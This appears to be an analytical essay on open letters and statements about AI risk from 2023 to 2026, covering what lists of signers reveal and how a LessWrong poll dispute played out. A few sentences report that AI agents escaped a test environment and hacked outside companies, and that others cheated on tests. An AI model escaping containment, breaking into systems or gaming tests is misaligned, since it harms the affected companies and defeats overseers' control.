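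*Why They're Worried* is a course paper without peer review, and its 37 contributors may not be typical, because signers with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. The students, Struckman and Kupiec, conducted most of the interviews about a month after the letter was published. Critics had already attacked it by then, so some signers may have played down how much of it they accepted. The paper mostly reports quotations, so readers can't work out what percentage of signers rejected which clause. But the quotations show that respected experts signed a text they largely disagreed with, and the institute acknowledges that not all signers agree with the letter completely.

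No agreed pause followed. Reiner believed that companies had slowed down a little, but said nobody could know. The institute's strongest claim is that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its ethical principles for AI. UNESCO had adopted those principles in 2021, so it was using the letter to repeat an earlier request.

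The letter may also have done harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) that it weakened the impact of the statement that came two months later. In his experience, opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, as if all such people had wanted a pause in 2023. He declined to sign it but was glad at the time that it existed, a reaction he now considers a mistake. He offers no measurements, but if he is right, the letter changed what readers believed about people who had never signed it.

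### The one-sentence statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center explained that people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to make this easier and to "create common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take those risks seriously. It suspected pluralistic ignorance, as described in the earlier sections, and tried to end it by publishing a list of signers.

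The list had more than 350 names at launch, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The signers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of what Time described as the three most advanced laboratories. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio also signed, but Yann LeCun of Meta, who had shared the Turing Award with them for work on neural networks, did not.

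Leading figures in the industry who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) points to an obvious reason: the statement contained no concrete actions that could limit what they did later. Its only sentence named extinction, so its claim about the danger was at least as strong as the pause letter's. Company heads could apparently accept a grim warning more easily than a six-month restriction on their own work.

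Signers interpreted even this short statement differently. The security expert Bruce Schneier later wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not on the word "extinction". A reader who knew only that he had signed would have misjudged his position on extinction, the part of the statement that made headlines.

Readers could also ask which signers were experts. Observer's headline, *Sam Altman, Grimes and Others Warn A.I. Poses an Extinction Threat* (2023), named a musician, Grimes. The center labels each signer as an AI scientist or another notable figure, so a sceptical reader can look only at the AI scientists and still find Hinton, Bengio and Russell.

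The statement achieved part of its aim. News outlets around the world named its signers, so anyone who followed AI could know that the heads of the main laboratories had acknowledged a risk of extinction, and could expect others who followed AI to know it too. Two months later, pollsters asked American voters about the statement. But no one seems to have compared experts' beliefs about each other before and after the statement was published, which would be needed to show how far it corrected those beliefs.

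The statement also doesn't commit its signers to any action. The analyst Avivah Litan, quoted in IT Brew, called it unprecedented for entrepreneurs to warn the public about their own technology, but said they kept working on it because of competition. Mowshowitz thinks many people have become less willing to take AI risk seriously since 2023, and suggests asking the original signers whether they would sign again. Their answers would show whether the common knowledge of 2023 is out of date.

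### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried again with a text between its own letter and the center's sentence. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably and the public strongly supports building it. In an introductory note, the institute says that it aims, as the center did, to create common knowledge, in this case of opposition to "a rush to superintelligence".

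The statement's list of signers was politically broader than the earlier ones. The first ten names included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Wozniak, along with Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. None of the ten ran a leading AI company. The statement had 32,214 signatures when Mowshowitz wrote about it, and the institute's page showed 134,015 in August 2026. Because anyone could sign, the total doesn't show what share of any group agreed, and its growth may only mean that more people had found the page. The institute's own polling is better evidence of public opinion. In it, 64 percent of respondents agreed with the statement and 5 percent favoured the status quo.

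The institute had no detailed plan for a prohibition, and people argued over whether it needed one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He argued that nobody would enjoy signing a policy to carry it out, because such a policy would require a global body with enormous power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people could first make it common knowledge that they cared about something, then work out specific plans. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, compared the statement to early demands for a ban on child labour, which campaigners made before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to carry out.

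Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet if the text had simply opposed building superintelligence at all. He objected to a ban that would last until someone proved the technology safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed. He had assumed the two conditions were added to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would really have kept quiet, but organisers still can't assume that a qualification will make a text more widely acceptable.

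Some readers ignored the wording of the superintelligence statement. Sriram Krishnan, then an AI adviser at the White House, called it a "Stop AI" letter, though it concerned only superintelligence. Nate Soares signed it although he would have written something different. No statement would collect many names if everyone held out for their preferred wording.

The statement has not led to a prohibition, but it showed that prominent people from rival political camps would publicly support one, which neither of the 2023 texts could show.

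### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published the next major statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They explained that society "may need the option to buy time" because companies might soon automate AI research, progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

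The plain-text copy of that day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signers. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267, almost a quarter, signed anonymously. Staff could also sign an earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", anonymously. The signers included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

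The list grew slowly after that. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signers on 30 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 1,324 on 2 August. About 86 percent of those names were on the list by the end of the first day, so the first outside readers saw close to the full list, including many of its best-known names.

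### Did 4 percent of the staff sign?

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of employees who had signed by the evening of the first day. Trask took the number of employees from LinkedIn. The last column of the table shows what the estimated shares would be if the true staff numbers were a quarter lower.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share | Share if staff numbers are a quarter lower |
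|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 13.1% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 5.6% |

Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name. This method can count someone twice if their job title repeats their employer's name, as some Google signers' titles do on the launch-day copy. That copy has 41 fewer signers from the three companies than Trask found, though some of the 41 may have signed later in the evening. The difference changes the overall share by less than 0.2 percentage points.

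LinkedIn's numbers are a larger source of error. They can include contractors and former employees who haven't updated their profiles, and they leave out employees without a profile. If LinkedIn overstates the number of staff, the true share is higher than Trask's figure, as in the last column.

A more serious problem is that the Google row may divide signers from the whole company by the staff of one part of it. Mowshowitz reads the denominator as the staff of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, but most of the Google signers gave their employer only as Google, and at least one worked for Google Cloud. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had more than 180,000 employees at the end of 2024. With that denominator, Google's share falls to about 0.1 percent and the overall share to about 0.6 percent. Without Google, the combined share for Anthropic and OpenAI is 5.6 percent.

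Most of Alphabet's staff have little to do with advanced AI, so the 0.6 percent figure is a poor guide to opinion among people who build it. The share of researchers who signed would be more informative, but calculating it would also require excluding signers in other jobs, such as a recruiter and an account executive. Mowshowitz points out that far more than 4 percent of the best-known people signed, which suggests that the organisers concentrated on senior staff.

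The share of staff who signed is only a minimum for the share who agreed, whichever denominator is used. By Trask's count, about 97 percent of OpenAI's staff had not signed by that evening, so a missing name there revealed almost nothing, unlike in the 2023 staff letter. Anthropic's higher share may reflect stronger agreement. But its chief executive had signed and almost half of all signers worked there, so its staff may also have been more likely to hear about the letter and more comfortable signing it.

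### Is the ambiguity a strength?

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the letter's wording as careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz defends the wording because he thinks the letter lies on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that a stronger text would have lost signers.

In his account, three choices attracted signers. The statement called for preparations, not an intervention. It used the word "pace" where earlier campaigns had used "pause" or "stop". And it didn't spell out the full scale of the danger, so people who disagreed about it could still sign. He would have preferred a more explicit text, but he accepts that the word "stop" would have put off many signers.

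Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He thought the opening sentence, that a better future with AI is "not guaranteed", was an odd way to describe a field whose experts disagree over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or more than 90. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He also objected to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because it presents AI as a good thing that needs extra care.

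Soares's most precise criticism is of the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects readers will think of recent incidents in which AI systems broke out of test environments, while signers may have in mind future systems that escape human control and wipe out humanity. Mentioning "security measures" and "oversight" makes the problem sound manageable by ordinary methods, which Soares thinks it isn't. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control.

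Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase about emerging risks is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thinks this was the right decision. He also prefers Soares's version of the clause. Soares is glad that the statement exists and praises its clear request for help. They mainly disagree about whether getting more names was worth being less candid.

The signers' comments confirm that they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI feared an "intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes so good at building better AI that progress accelerates out of control, and he wanted a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted to keep open the option of an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

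Ball, who had joined OpenAI since criticising the Statement on Superintelligence, also signed. He wrote that he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. His signature is a good example of the support gained by the narrower wording. He had rejected a prohibition because nobody had explained how to carry it out, and this statement called for working that out.

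The tally is fairly clear evidence of support for the request itself, since people who want a ban and people who don't can both want tools for slowing down. It doesn't show how dangerous the signers think AI is, so Soares's objection holds on that question. The typical signer among the 1,324 could fear a few more security breaches or human extinction. However, nobody has tested how many employees would have signed Soares's version, so Mowshowitz's claim that the authors got the best available compromise is a guess.

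### What followed the letter, and what it caused

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but this doesn't show that employees had changed their employers' minds. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 June, almost two months earlier, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause. Nolan's report suggests that the idea of tools to "deliberately pace" AI development also came from Anthropic's research that month.

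On 21 July, just before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman said he felt this breach "viscerally". Anyone who became more willing to slow AI down that week could have been reacting to the breach, the letter or both.

The same difficulty applies to *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), which the sponsors of three state laws on AI safety issued on 3 September. They called the question of how to protect the public even more urgent and cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. These incidents would have given them a reason to speak even if no employee had signed anything.

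Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who is on the launch-day list, resigned publicly that month. He warned that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Signing may have made it easier for him to go further, as attending one protest did for the students in Hong Kong. But the same worry may have led him both to sign and to resign. Days later, Amodei and Altman called for slower development (ABC Color, 2026, *Científicos y juristas advierten que Anthropic no es segura*), an idea both had already backed in July.

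The best evidence of an effect concerns readers' beliefs about the signers. Mowshowitz wrote that the letter made him more hopeful, partly because he hadn't known that such a text could win this much support. Kokotajlo published revised probabilities for how the world might handle AI, largely in response to the letter and partly in response to other evidence from the previous two months. These are two people who already followed AI closely, but they describe the change a public list should produce, in which readers learn how many insiders share a concern.

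Commenters under Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether the letter would influence the government. One argued that employees' letters work when they pressure management, as in the OpenAI dispute of 2023, and doubted that this one would change American policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful. In his experience, officials don't know which issues matter, and a credible public signal gives them cover to take a wider range of actions. Reiner had hoped that the pause letter would give companies similar cover.

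Policymakers were also hearing from companies that defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison describes a letter to that effect, dated 24 July, whose signers included Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon. Its 235 signers were organisations, so that number can't be meaningfully compared with the 1,324 employees. OpenAI later added its name, so it supported both texts within a short time. The texts don't contradict each other, but an official who read only the lists of supporters might not see what OpenAI wanted most.

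### Statements that criticise developers

In October 2026, 463 AI experts from 34 countries signed a letter about the July breach and similar incidents at other companies. According to dpa-AFX, they criticised organisations for testing AI systems in environments that were not isolated enough. They asked developers to "air gap" by default any system capable of cyberattacks, which means keeping it on computers with no connection to outside networks. They also called for an international body to set standards for containment, record failures and eventually make them public.

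This text was far more specific than "Pacing the Frontier", and a reader can tell fairly precisely what its signers want. It was clearer partly because it covered less, so an expert could support air gaps without taking a view on extinction or how fast AI should develop. Hinton, Bengio and Russell had also signed the 2023 sentence and the Statement on Superintelligence, so anyone who had read those lists learned little from their names and more from the other 460. There is no evidence yet that any developer changed its practices because of the letter, and the incidents had already given companies good reason to do so.

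The Center for AI Safety published its "MisAnthropic" statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The center wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control. It also accused Anthropic of using an image of safety to attract investors and employees while weakening its commitments and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Amodei was one of the most prominent signers of the center's 2023 statement.

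The National counted at least 80 signers. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) names among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of developing AI as fast as possible. Tegmark, who wants to slow AI development, also signed. The statement harshly criticized one company but left open whether its mistake was to build dangerous technology or to warn people about it, so both Verdon and Tegmark could sign. They could hardly have agreed on a text about what AI companies should do.

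The evidence for the charges doesn't depend on how many people made them. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate, which anyone can check by comparing the two versions of its policy. Whether the company is unsafe is a matter of judgment. Exame points out that the signers made an accusation about the company's conduct and did not test its models, and that an independent trust can still elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Readers might discount Igor Babuschkin because he co-founded the rival company xAI, but that reason doesn't apply to Pearl, a computer scientist with a Turing Award.

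Tegmark urged people to think twice before investing. The sale went ahead, raising 81.3 billion dollars and valuing Anthropic at about 1.5 trillion, according to Mint. The National reported an expected price of 83 dollars a share, above the initial range of 70 to 78 that ABC Color gave. The outcome is weak evidence about the statement's influence on investors, most of whom had probably decided whether to buy before it came out.

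## The LessWrong dispute over a statement of support

In 2025 Liron Shapira posted *Statement of Support for “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* on LessWrong so that users would know how many of them backed the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He called this "mutual knowledge", by which he meant common knowledge. The organisers of the earlier statements wanted to reach governments, companies and the public, but Shapira wrote his for the forum's users. Some of them objected to having such a statement there at all.

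### Three clauses and a change of wording

A supporter of the book, in Shapira's sense, accepts three things:

1. The book's thesis is likely, or at least "all-too-plausibly", right.
2. The world is much better off in expectation if the book becomes an extremely popular bestseller.
3. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, deserves general respect and more credit and attention than it gets.

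The thesis in clause 1 was originally that superintelligent AI built in the next decade or two would have a "terrifyingly high (15%+)" chance of killing everyone soon afterwards. One user called this an absurd summary, because the book makes a much stronger claim, and asked why Shapira had picked 15 percent rather than 80 or 95. Shapira then replaced the summary with the book's own wording, that building superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques "will cause human extinction".

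The same user was undecided about the original version, putting the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 percent and the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 30 percent. If a takeover is the only route to extinction, those estimates imply a 13.5 percent chance of extinction, just under Shapira's threshold. With a numerical threshold, readers could at least check which side they were on. A reader whose estimate was 20 percent clearly passed the old test, but under the new wording she has to decide whether 20 percent counts as "all-too-plausibly right". The new wording was fairer to the book, but it made the answers harder to interpret.

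This critic of the 15 percent figure also had reservations about the other clauses. The critic thought that wanting a bestseller was probably right, though this was unclear, and that MIRI's public arguments were underrated while LessWrong readers overrated its technical work. Shapira left both clauses out of the comment he posted as a poll, so someone who clicked "agree" there endorsed only the thesis.

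Nobody in the thread summed up the votes, and Shapira gave no figure when he discussed the episode on his podcast nine months later. The written replies mainly show that people close to his position wanted to word it differently. One user thought the title "more true than not" and put the chance of doom at around 60 percent, but was endorsing only the sentence and had found the book underwhelming on a skim. Another agreed but added that humanity, if very lucky, might live on like stray dogs, whose fate humans decide. A third had preordered the book and bought two extra copies, one of them for a mathematics professor. This user wanted the professor to think about the arguments and did not consider that support for MIRI or any particular book.

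Even with a count, the poll's result would have depended on how unsure readers responded. When a reader said that "all-too-plausibly" could mean anything, Shapira told people in the grey area not to count themselves as supporters, to flip a coin, or to stay out. Suppose 60 readers agree, 20 disagree and 20 are unsure. The share agreeing is 60 percent if the unsure click "disagree", about 70 percent if they flip coins, and 75 percent if they abstain.

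### What Shapira's argument needs

Shapira's case rests on four premises: most LessWrong users already agree with the book, newcomers and visitors can't see this, making the agreement visible would help both members and outsiders, and LessWrong is a proper place to do it.

He offered no survey to support the claim that most users agree. He thought the belief was about as much of a consensus on LessWrong as the Center for AI Safety's sentence was among AI experts, and he wrote "many (most?)" in the post. This uncertainty doesn't undermine the argument, because a fair poll would have been useful even if it had shown him to be wrong. But it is a reason not to start with a statement of support, which records only agreement.

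His argument about visibility was stronger. Long-standing users had seen years of signals that people on the site took extinction seriously, but recent arrivals had not, and the front page was full of criticism of the book. The site did carry a banner mentioning the book, which showed that the site's team thought it worth noticing but didn't show what users thought of it.

### "Support" as a banner

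Shapira's most persistent critic in the thread objected first to the word "support". The critic wrote that a book doesn't need help, and that "I support *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*" means nothing outside a political game. Shapira answered that the word was shorthand for the clauses underneath, and that he was open to replacing it with something like "I largely agree". The critic agreed that this would be better, but then told him to keep "support" because it suited the political coalition he seemed to be building, and to build that coalition somewhere else.

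The critic was drawing on *Ethnic Tension and Meaningless Arguments*, a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander. Alexander writes that most people can say at once whether they are pro-Israel, pro-Palestine or neutral. Hardly anyone asks what the question means, although it isn't about a specific fact, moral principle or policy. He also describes a two-step trick. Someone defines religion as the belief that there is beauty and order in the universe, and a listener who shares that belief accepts that she is religious. Her warm feeling about the word then carries over to a creator God, who was not part of the definition.

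This fits Shapira's first draft rather well. A reader who accepted a 15 percent risk would have become a "supporter" of a book that describes extinction as close to certain, and people who saw the total could have assumed she shared the book's view. Most of that problem went away once Shapira quoted the book and polled only its thesis. After he discussed the exchange on his podcast, the critic edited the comment to say that "support" does mean something within a political game, and that the real disagreement was about where to play it.

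### Would names persuade members to add more names?

The critic's second objection was groupthink. The critic argued that the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement worked because the public relies on experts to learn about AI and cared what they thought. But only LessWrong users care what LessWrong users think, the critic said, so a statement there could persuade only other users. Those it persuaded would sign, making it more persuasive and drawing more signatures. The critic added that if this was unlikely to happen, the plan was unlikely to work at all.

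That last step doesn't follow. The critic acknowledged that groupthink comes in degrees, and a statement can succeed with a low degree of it. Suppose 100 users sign because they already agree, and every 100 names lead ten undecided readers to sign too. Those ten lead one more to sign, and the list stops at about 111. This achieves what Shapira wanted, and only about one in ten signers is copying others. If every 100 names lead 50 readers to sign, the list ends at 200 and half of the signers are copying. If every 100 names lead 100 or more to sign, the list grows until no undecided readers are left.

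The list could also work without persuading anyone about AI. A user who has believed the thesis for years without saying so may sign once she sees that others have, as in Granovetter's crowds, even though their signatures didn't change her belief. Shapira described his aim as aggregating beliefs that people already held, which he considered part of thinking well together.

But he couldn't show the list only to people who already agreed and had kept quiet. Newcomers with no opinion would have seen it too, and nobody could have told the two groups' signatures apart afterwards. Neither side knew what share of undecided readers a hundred names would persuade, and the seriousness of the groupthink objection depends on that share.

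Outside attention may also have affected the thread. Shapira posted about the exchange on X, where he accused LessWrong of "crab-bucketing" (pulling others back down, like crabs in a bucket) anyone who tried to make a majority belief visible. The critic, who doesn't use X, noticed that voting on the comments had changed and guessed that someone had shared the conversation. If so, some of the votes came from Shapira's followers, and the scores reflected the opinion of regular users less accurately.

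### Do outsiders care what the forum thinks?

Shapira expected people wondering how seriously to take the book to check the forum its co-author had founded. He accepted that his case would be about half as strong if only LessWrong users cared about LessWrong's opinion. The remaining half was the benefit to members.

The two then argued about what the forum is for. Shapira thought its goal was to lead the world to correct opinions on important topics. The critic pointed to the site's own description, in which users apply lessons about rationality to whatever interests them, with no mention of leading anyone. Shapira then cited Yudkowsky's older writing, where rationality is supposed to help people achieve what matters to them. The critic also argued that a forum could have the goal of influencing outsiders and still have no influence over them, a simpler point that Shapira never answered well.

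Later events do little to support his argument about outsiders. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Shapira and his guest Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, agree that the book found its audience anyway. Elmore says she hears every day about people who joined her group after reading it, and both credit it with influencing Senator Bernie Sanders. So the book did not need a favorable front page on LessWrong to reach politicians. It might have reached more of them with one, but nobody has shown that any outsider thought less of the book after looking at the forum.

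### Is the forum the place for it?

The user who clicked "agree" but refused to upvote the post was worried about the whole site. Shapira hadn't asked for upvotes, but he had complained about how the front page looked and then posted a claim for people to endorse. The user saw this combination as a "standard terrible failure mode for discussion spaces". Shapira later confirmed part of the suspicion, writing that if support turned out to be widespread, he would like the front page to look the way most people expect a supportive page to look around a big event.

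According to Shapira, the LessWrong team largely agreed with his opponents. They told him that the book was great and that users were very interested in it, but that the site was not meant for promotion. They wanted to highlight new information, and a good book by Yudkowsky contained little of that for people who already knew his work. This rule is sensible for regular users but works less well for newcomers, who may find the regulars' agreement more surprising than anything else on the site.

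Shapira pressed the point because he knew of no other community around MIRI and thought nobody else would fill the role if LessWrong declined to support the book. Elmore went further and concluded from the cool reception that many users had never really been trying to save the world. That doesn't follow, since a person can believe the book's thesis and still want LessWrong to stay a place for argument. Elmore also has a stake in the book's reception, as PauseAI US ran launch events for it in about four American cities.

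The critic left the thread saying that they did not object to coordination or politics, but would use LessWrong less if such statements became common. If people leave over a statement they disagree with, their absence will distort later polls by making agreement look more widespread.

### The compromise

When asked what smaller change would satisfy them, the critic described a different post. Its author would be curious about how much readers actually agreed and would quote claims from the book in separate comments. Readers would mark each claim "agree" or "disagree", or preferably use probability reacts. Anyone could reject a question or add more claims. The critic would probably strongly upvote such a post if it used concrete claims and no leading phrases.

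Shapira thanked the critic and replied that reactions to such a post would be a stronger signal of agreement than his own statement, to the extent that the agreement existed. Both had made large concessions, the critic by accepting a public tally of members' views on the book and Shapira by accepting a format that might embarrass him.

The poll he posted only partly did this. It invited LessWrong users to build shared knowledge of what they believe, but it contained only one claim, which still began with "I support" and included "all-too-plausibly". A poll with several quoted claims would have distinguished people who fear extinction from those who accept the book's explanation of why it would happen.

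### The same argument in older essays

LessWrong users have argued about agreement and politics since the site began, and Yudkowsky supplied arguments for both sides. His 2009 essay *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate* describes a situation much like the one on Shapira's front page. Yudkowsky had once written a fundraising appeal for a non-profit and sent it to several mailing lists. People immediately posted their reasons for not donating. Others donated, some with enthusiastic private notes, but none of them said so on the lists, so each donor saw only objections there and couldn't know about the other donors. Yudkowsky concluded that a group that welcomes disagreement but is embarrassed by agreement hears only some of its members' honest thoughts.

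This is one anecdote, from the person who wanted the money, but it shows how a community can end up with a misleading picture of itself without anybody lying. It also suggests that people who agree could say so in the ordinary discussion, which is a milder remedy than a statement of support.

In *Lonely Dissent* (2007), Yudkowsky discussed Asch's finding that people conform much less once one other person breaks with the majority. He argued that being the first to dissent is far harder than joining an existing rebellion, comparing it to wearing a clown suit to school rather than wearing black.

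A LessWrong user who is alone among colleagues in saying that AI may kill everyone would feel less alone after seeing a long list of people who agree. On LessWrong itself, the lone dissenter may be the user who thinks the book is wrong, and the same list would isolate him further. A poll could show him that others share his view too, if, say, a fifth of the answers were "disagree".

Shapira's critic cited *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), in which Yudkowsky warned that people in a political fight treat arguments as soldiers, so that questioning a weak argument on one's own side feels like treason. The critic extended this to surveys, saying that in such a fight they become statements of support. But the essay makes a narrower argument than its reputation suggests. Yudkowsky mainly asked writers not to bring party politics into examples that didn't need it, and he said he wasn't calling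 for the blog to be apolitical. The essay therefore offers clearer support for wording a poll neutrally than for keeping it off the site.

### Researchers who agreed and still did not sign

The LessWrong critics mostly objected to the venue, but other people withheld their names for different reasons. In 2025 Bagiński and Buteau argued that people who had joined AI companies to make AI safer, and who thought the race was unacceptably likely to end in catastrophe, should say publicly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence. They also circulated a short statement in favour of banning superintelligence, mainly among safety researchers outside the leading companies. Some people agreed with the statement but declined to sign it. The organisers then published the reasons they had heard and answered each one.

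They presented the sentence as a way to draw attention. They thought it was a poor tool for thinking, and that people who wanted to understand the issue should go on to read something longer. They hoped its existence would astonish members of the public who did not know that so many researchers held this view. The table lists the reasons that need only a brief reply.

| Reason for not signing | The organisers' answer |
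|---|---|
| I already speak about this in public | A shared sentence makes your position count for more, at little cost |
| I would word it differently | So would everyone, and no list can carry a separate text for each signer |
| It leaves out my main concern | Adding it would drive away people with other concerns |
| I judge facts, and this is policy | Policymakers say they need clear signals from experts, and silence isn't neutral |
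| I'm not really an expert | The list can state what role each signer has held |
| I wouldn't support a permanent ban | No ban is permanent; this one should be about as hard to reverse as those on cloning or ozone-destroying chemicals |
| It has no mechanism for lifting the ban | Scientific agreement and public support would lift it, perhaps later than they should |
| Superintelligence is too valuable to give up | Countries have given up valuable technologies before, human cloning among them |

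The answer about policy is weaker than it looks. An expert on how AI systems fail may know no more than other people about whether a ban could be enforced, but a list of such experts lends their authority to both the warning and the policy. The organisers partly concede this when they say that experts can't judge when a pause should happen. A safer statement for these signers would describe the danger and leave the remedy to others, roughly as the Center for AI Safety's did.

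#### Ambiguity

Some researchers disliked an ambiguous term in the statement. The organisers replied that any short text for a large coalition has this problem, and that changing a word means going back to everyone who has already signed. Both points are true and explain why the ambiguity is there, but they don't show that it is harmless.

Buteau reports that a policymaker, the kind of reader the 2023 sentence on extinction was meant for, told him it wasn't clearly a call for international cooperation. It could plausibly be read as just a request for more money for the signers' own research.

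The word "ban" has the same weakness. In the discussion of the earlier post, someone working on AI capabilities at OpenAI rejected any ban or pause on AI and called the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades "tiny". They also said they would "happily support a preemptive ban on dangerous ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Both this person and a researcher who expects to die unless governments act now could sign a loosely worded statement. One commenter preferred "some form of global ban or pause", which at least shows that signers differ over how long the stop should last.

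Ambiguity does little harm when every meaning a signer might have had in mind supports the conclusion readers draw. Readers can conclude from a signature on "ban or pause" that the signer wants development to stop for at least a while, since both options involve stopping, but not that the signer expects extinction soon.

#### Inaccuracy

The organisers accepted that people who strongly agreed with the core of the statement, but found that it misdescribed their view, had a good reason not to sign. They asked these people to weigh that reason against the difficulty of publicising their own views, since one researcher might have to write a bestseller and go on many podcasts to make her exact position as widely known as the statement.

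Elsewhere they proposed a useful rule, that people should sign a statement if it contains nothing they believe to be false and publish their caveats separately. This lets people sign a statement that is incomplete but not one that is untrue. In a footnote, however, they weakened the rule by saying that "the sky is blue" isn't strictly true either, but can be true enough when powerful people insist that it is green. A determined organiser could use that exception to justify almost any sentence.

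The separate caveats are also less useful than they sound, because most readers see only the sentence and the number of names. The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement handles this better by letting signers place up to 600 characters of explanation next to their names. Mowshowitz, who signed it, says nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying is very low, while the statement asks for broad scientific agreement and strong public support. The two conditions could give different answers if scientists agreed on a risk that he still found too high. But he considers nothing in the text false, so he could sign it honestly under the stricter version of the rule.

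#### Exposure

When people said they didn't want to put themselves forward, the organisers called this a fair preference and invited them to say which colleagues, or how many signatures, would make them comfortable signing.

They were more critical of silence in general, and argued that every silent expert makes the public a little more confident that there is nothing to worry about. But they had just collected a dozen reasons why people who agree don't sign, which weakens their argument because it makes a missing name poor evidence of disagreement. The public may well draw the wrong conclusion from silence, but that is partly the fault of how people read lists of signatures.

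The risk of speaking also depends on the employer. A Google DeepMind researcher expected that publicly calling for a ban would either go unnoticed or annoy colleagues and reduce the researcher's influence. An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities wrote in the same discussion that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and reported regularly saying such things at work without much social penalty. These are two individuals, and people who had suffered for speaking would be less likely to describe it in that discussion.

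The Google DeepMind researcher also predicted that it would be shocking if more than 50 employees of AI companies called for everyone, including their own employer, to shut down. Less than a year later, more than 1,100 signed "Pacing the Frontier". They asked only for the means to slow development, so the forecast still stands. But the difference between the two numbers gives some idea of how many more people may put their names to a softer request.

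#### Limited political capital

The last major objection is that people worried about AI can make only so many public demands before others stop listening, so they should save their credibility for a better moment, perhaps after a catastrophe. The organisers doubted that signing uses up credibility. They pointed to the strength of the arguments and to well-funded opponents who will keep making their case if the other side stays quiet. They also compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch the large animal only if they all go after it, because people who hold back for a later opportunity may cause the present one to fail.

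Mowshowitz blames the 2023 pause letter for lasting mockery, which is evidence against the claim that signing has no downside. But that letter attached a six-month deadline to a particular generation of models, so its critics could point out that the deadline had passed without disaster. Buteau still found the one-sentence statement on extinction useful in conversation two years after its release. Demands that look worse with time seem to hurt credibility more than the number of statements does.

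The organisers respond more convincingly to the advice to wait for a catastrophe. They cite the economist Milton Friedman's idea that a crisis opens the way for policies that somebody has already prepared. In the week after a disaster, an official has little time to find out what researchers think, but can use a list that already exists.

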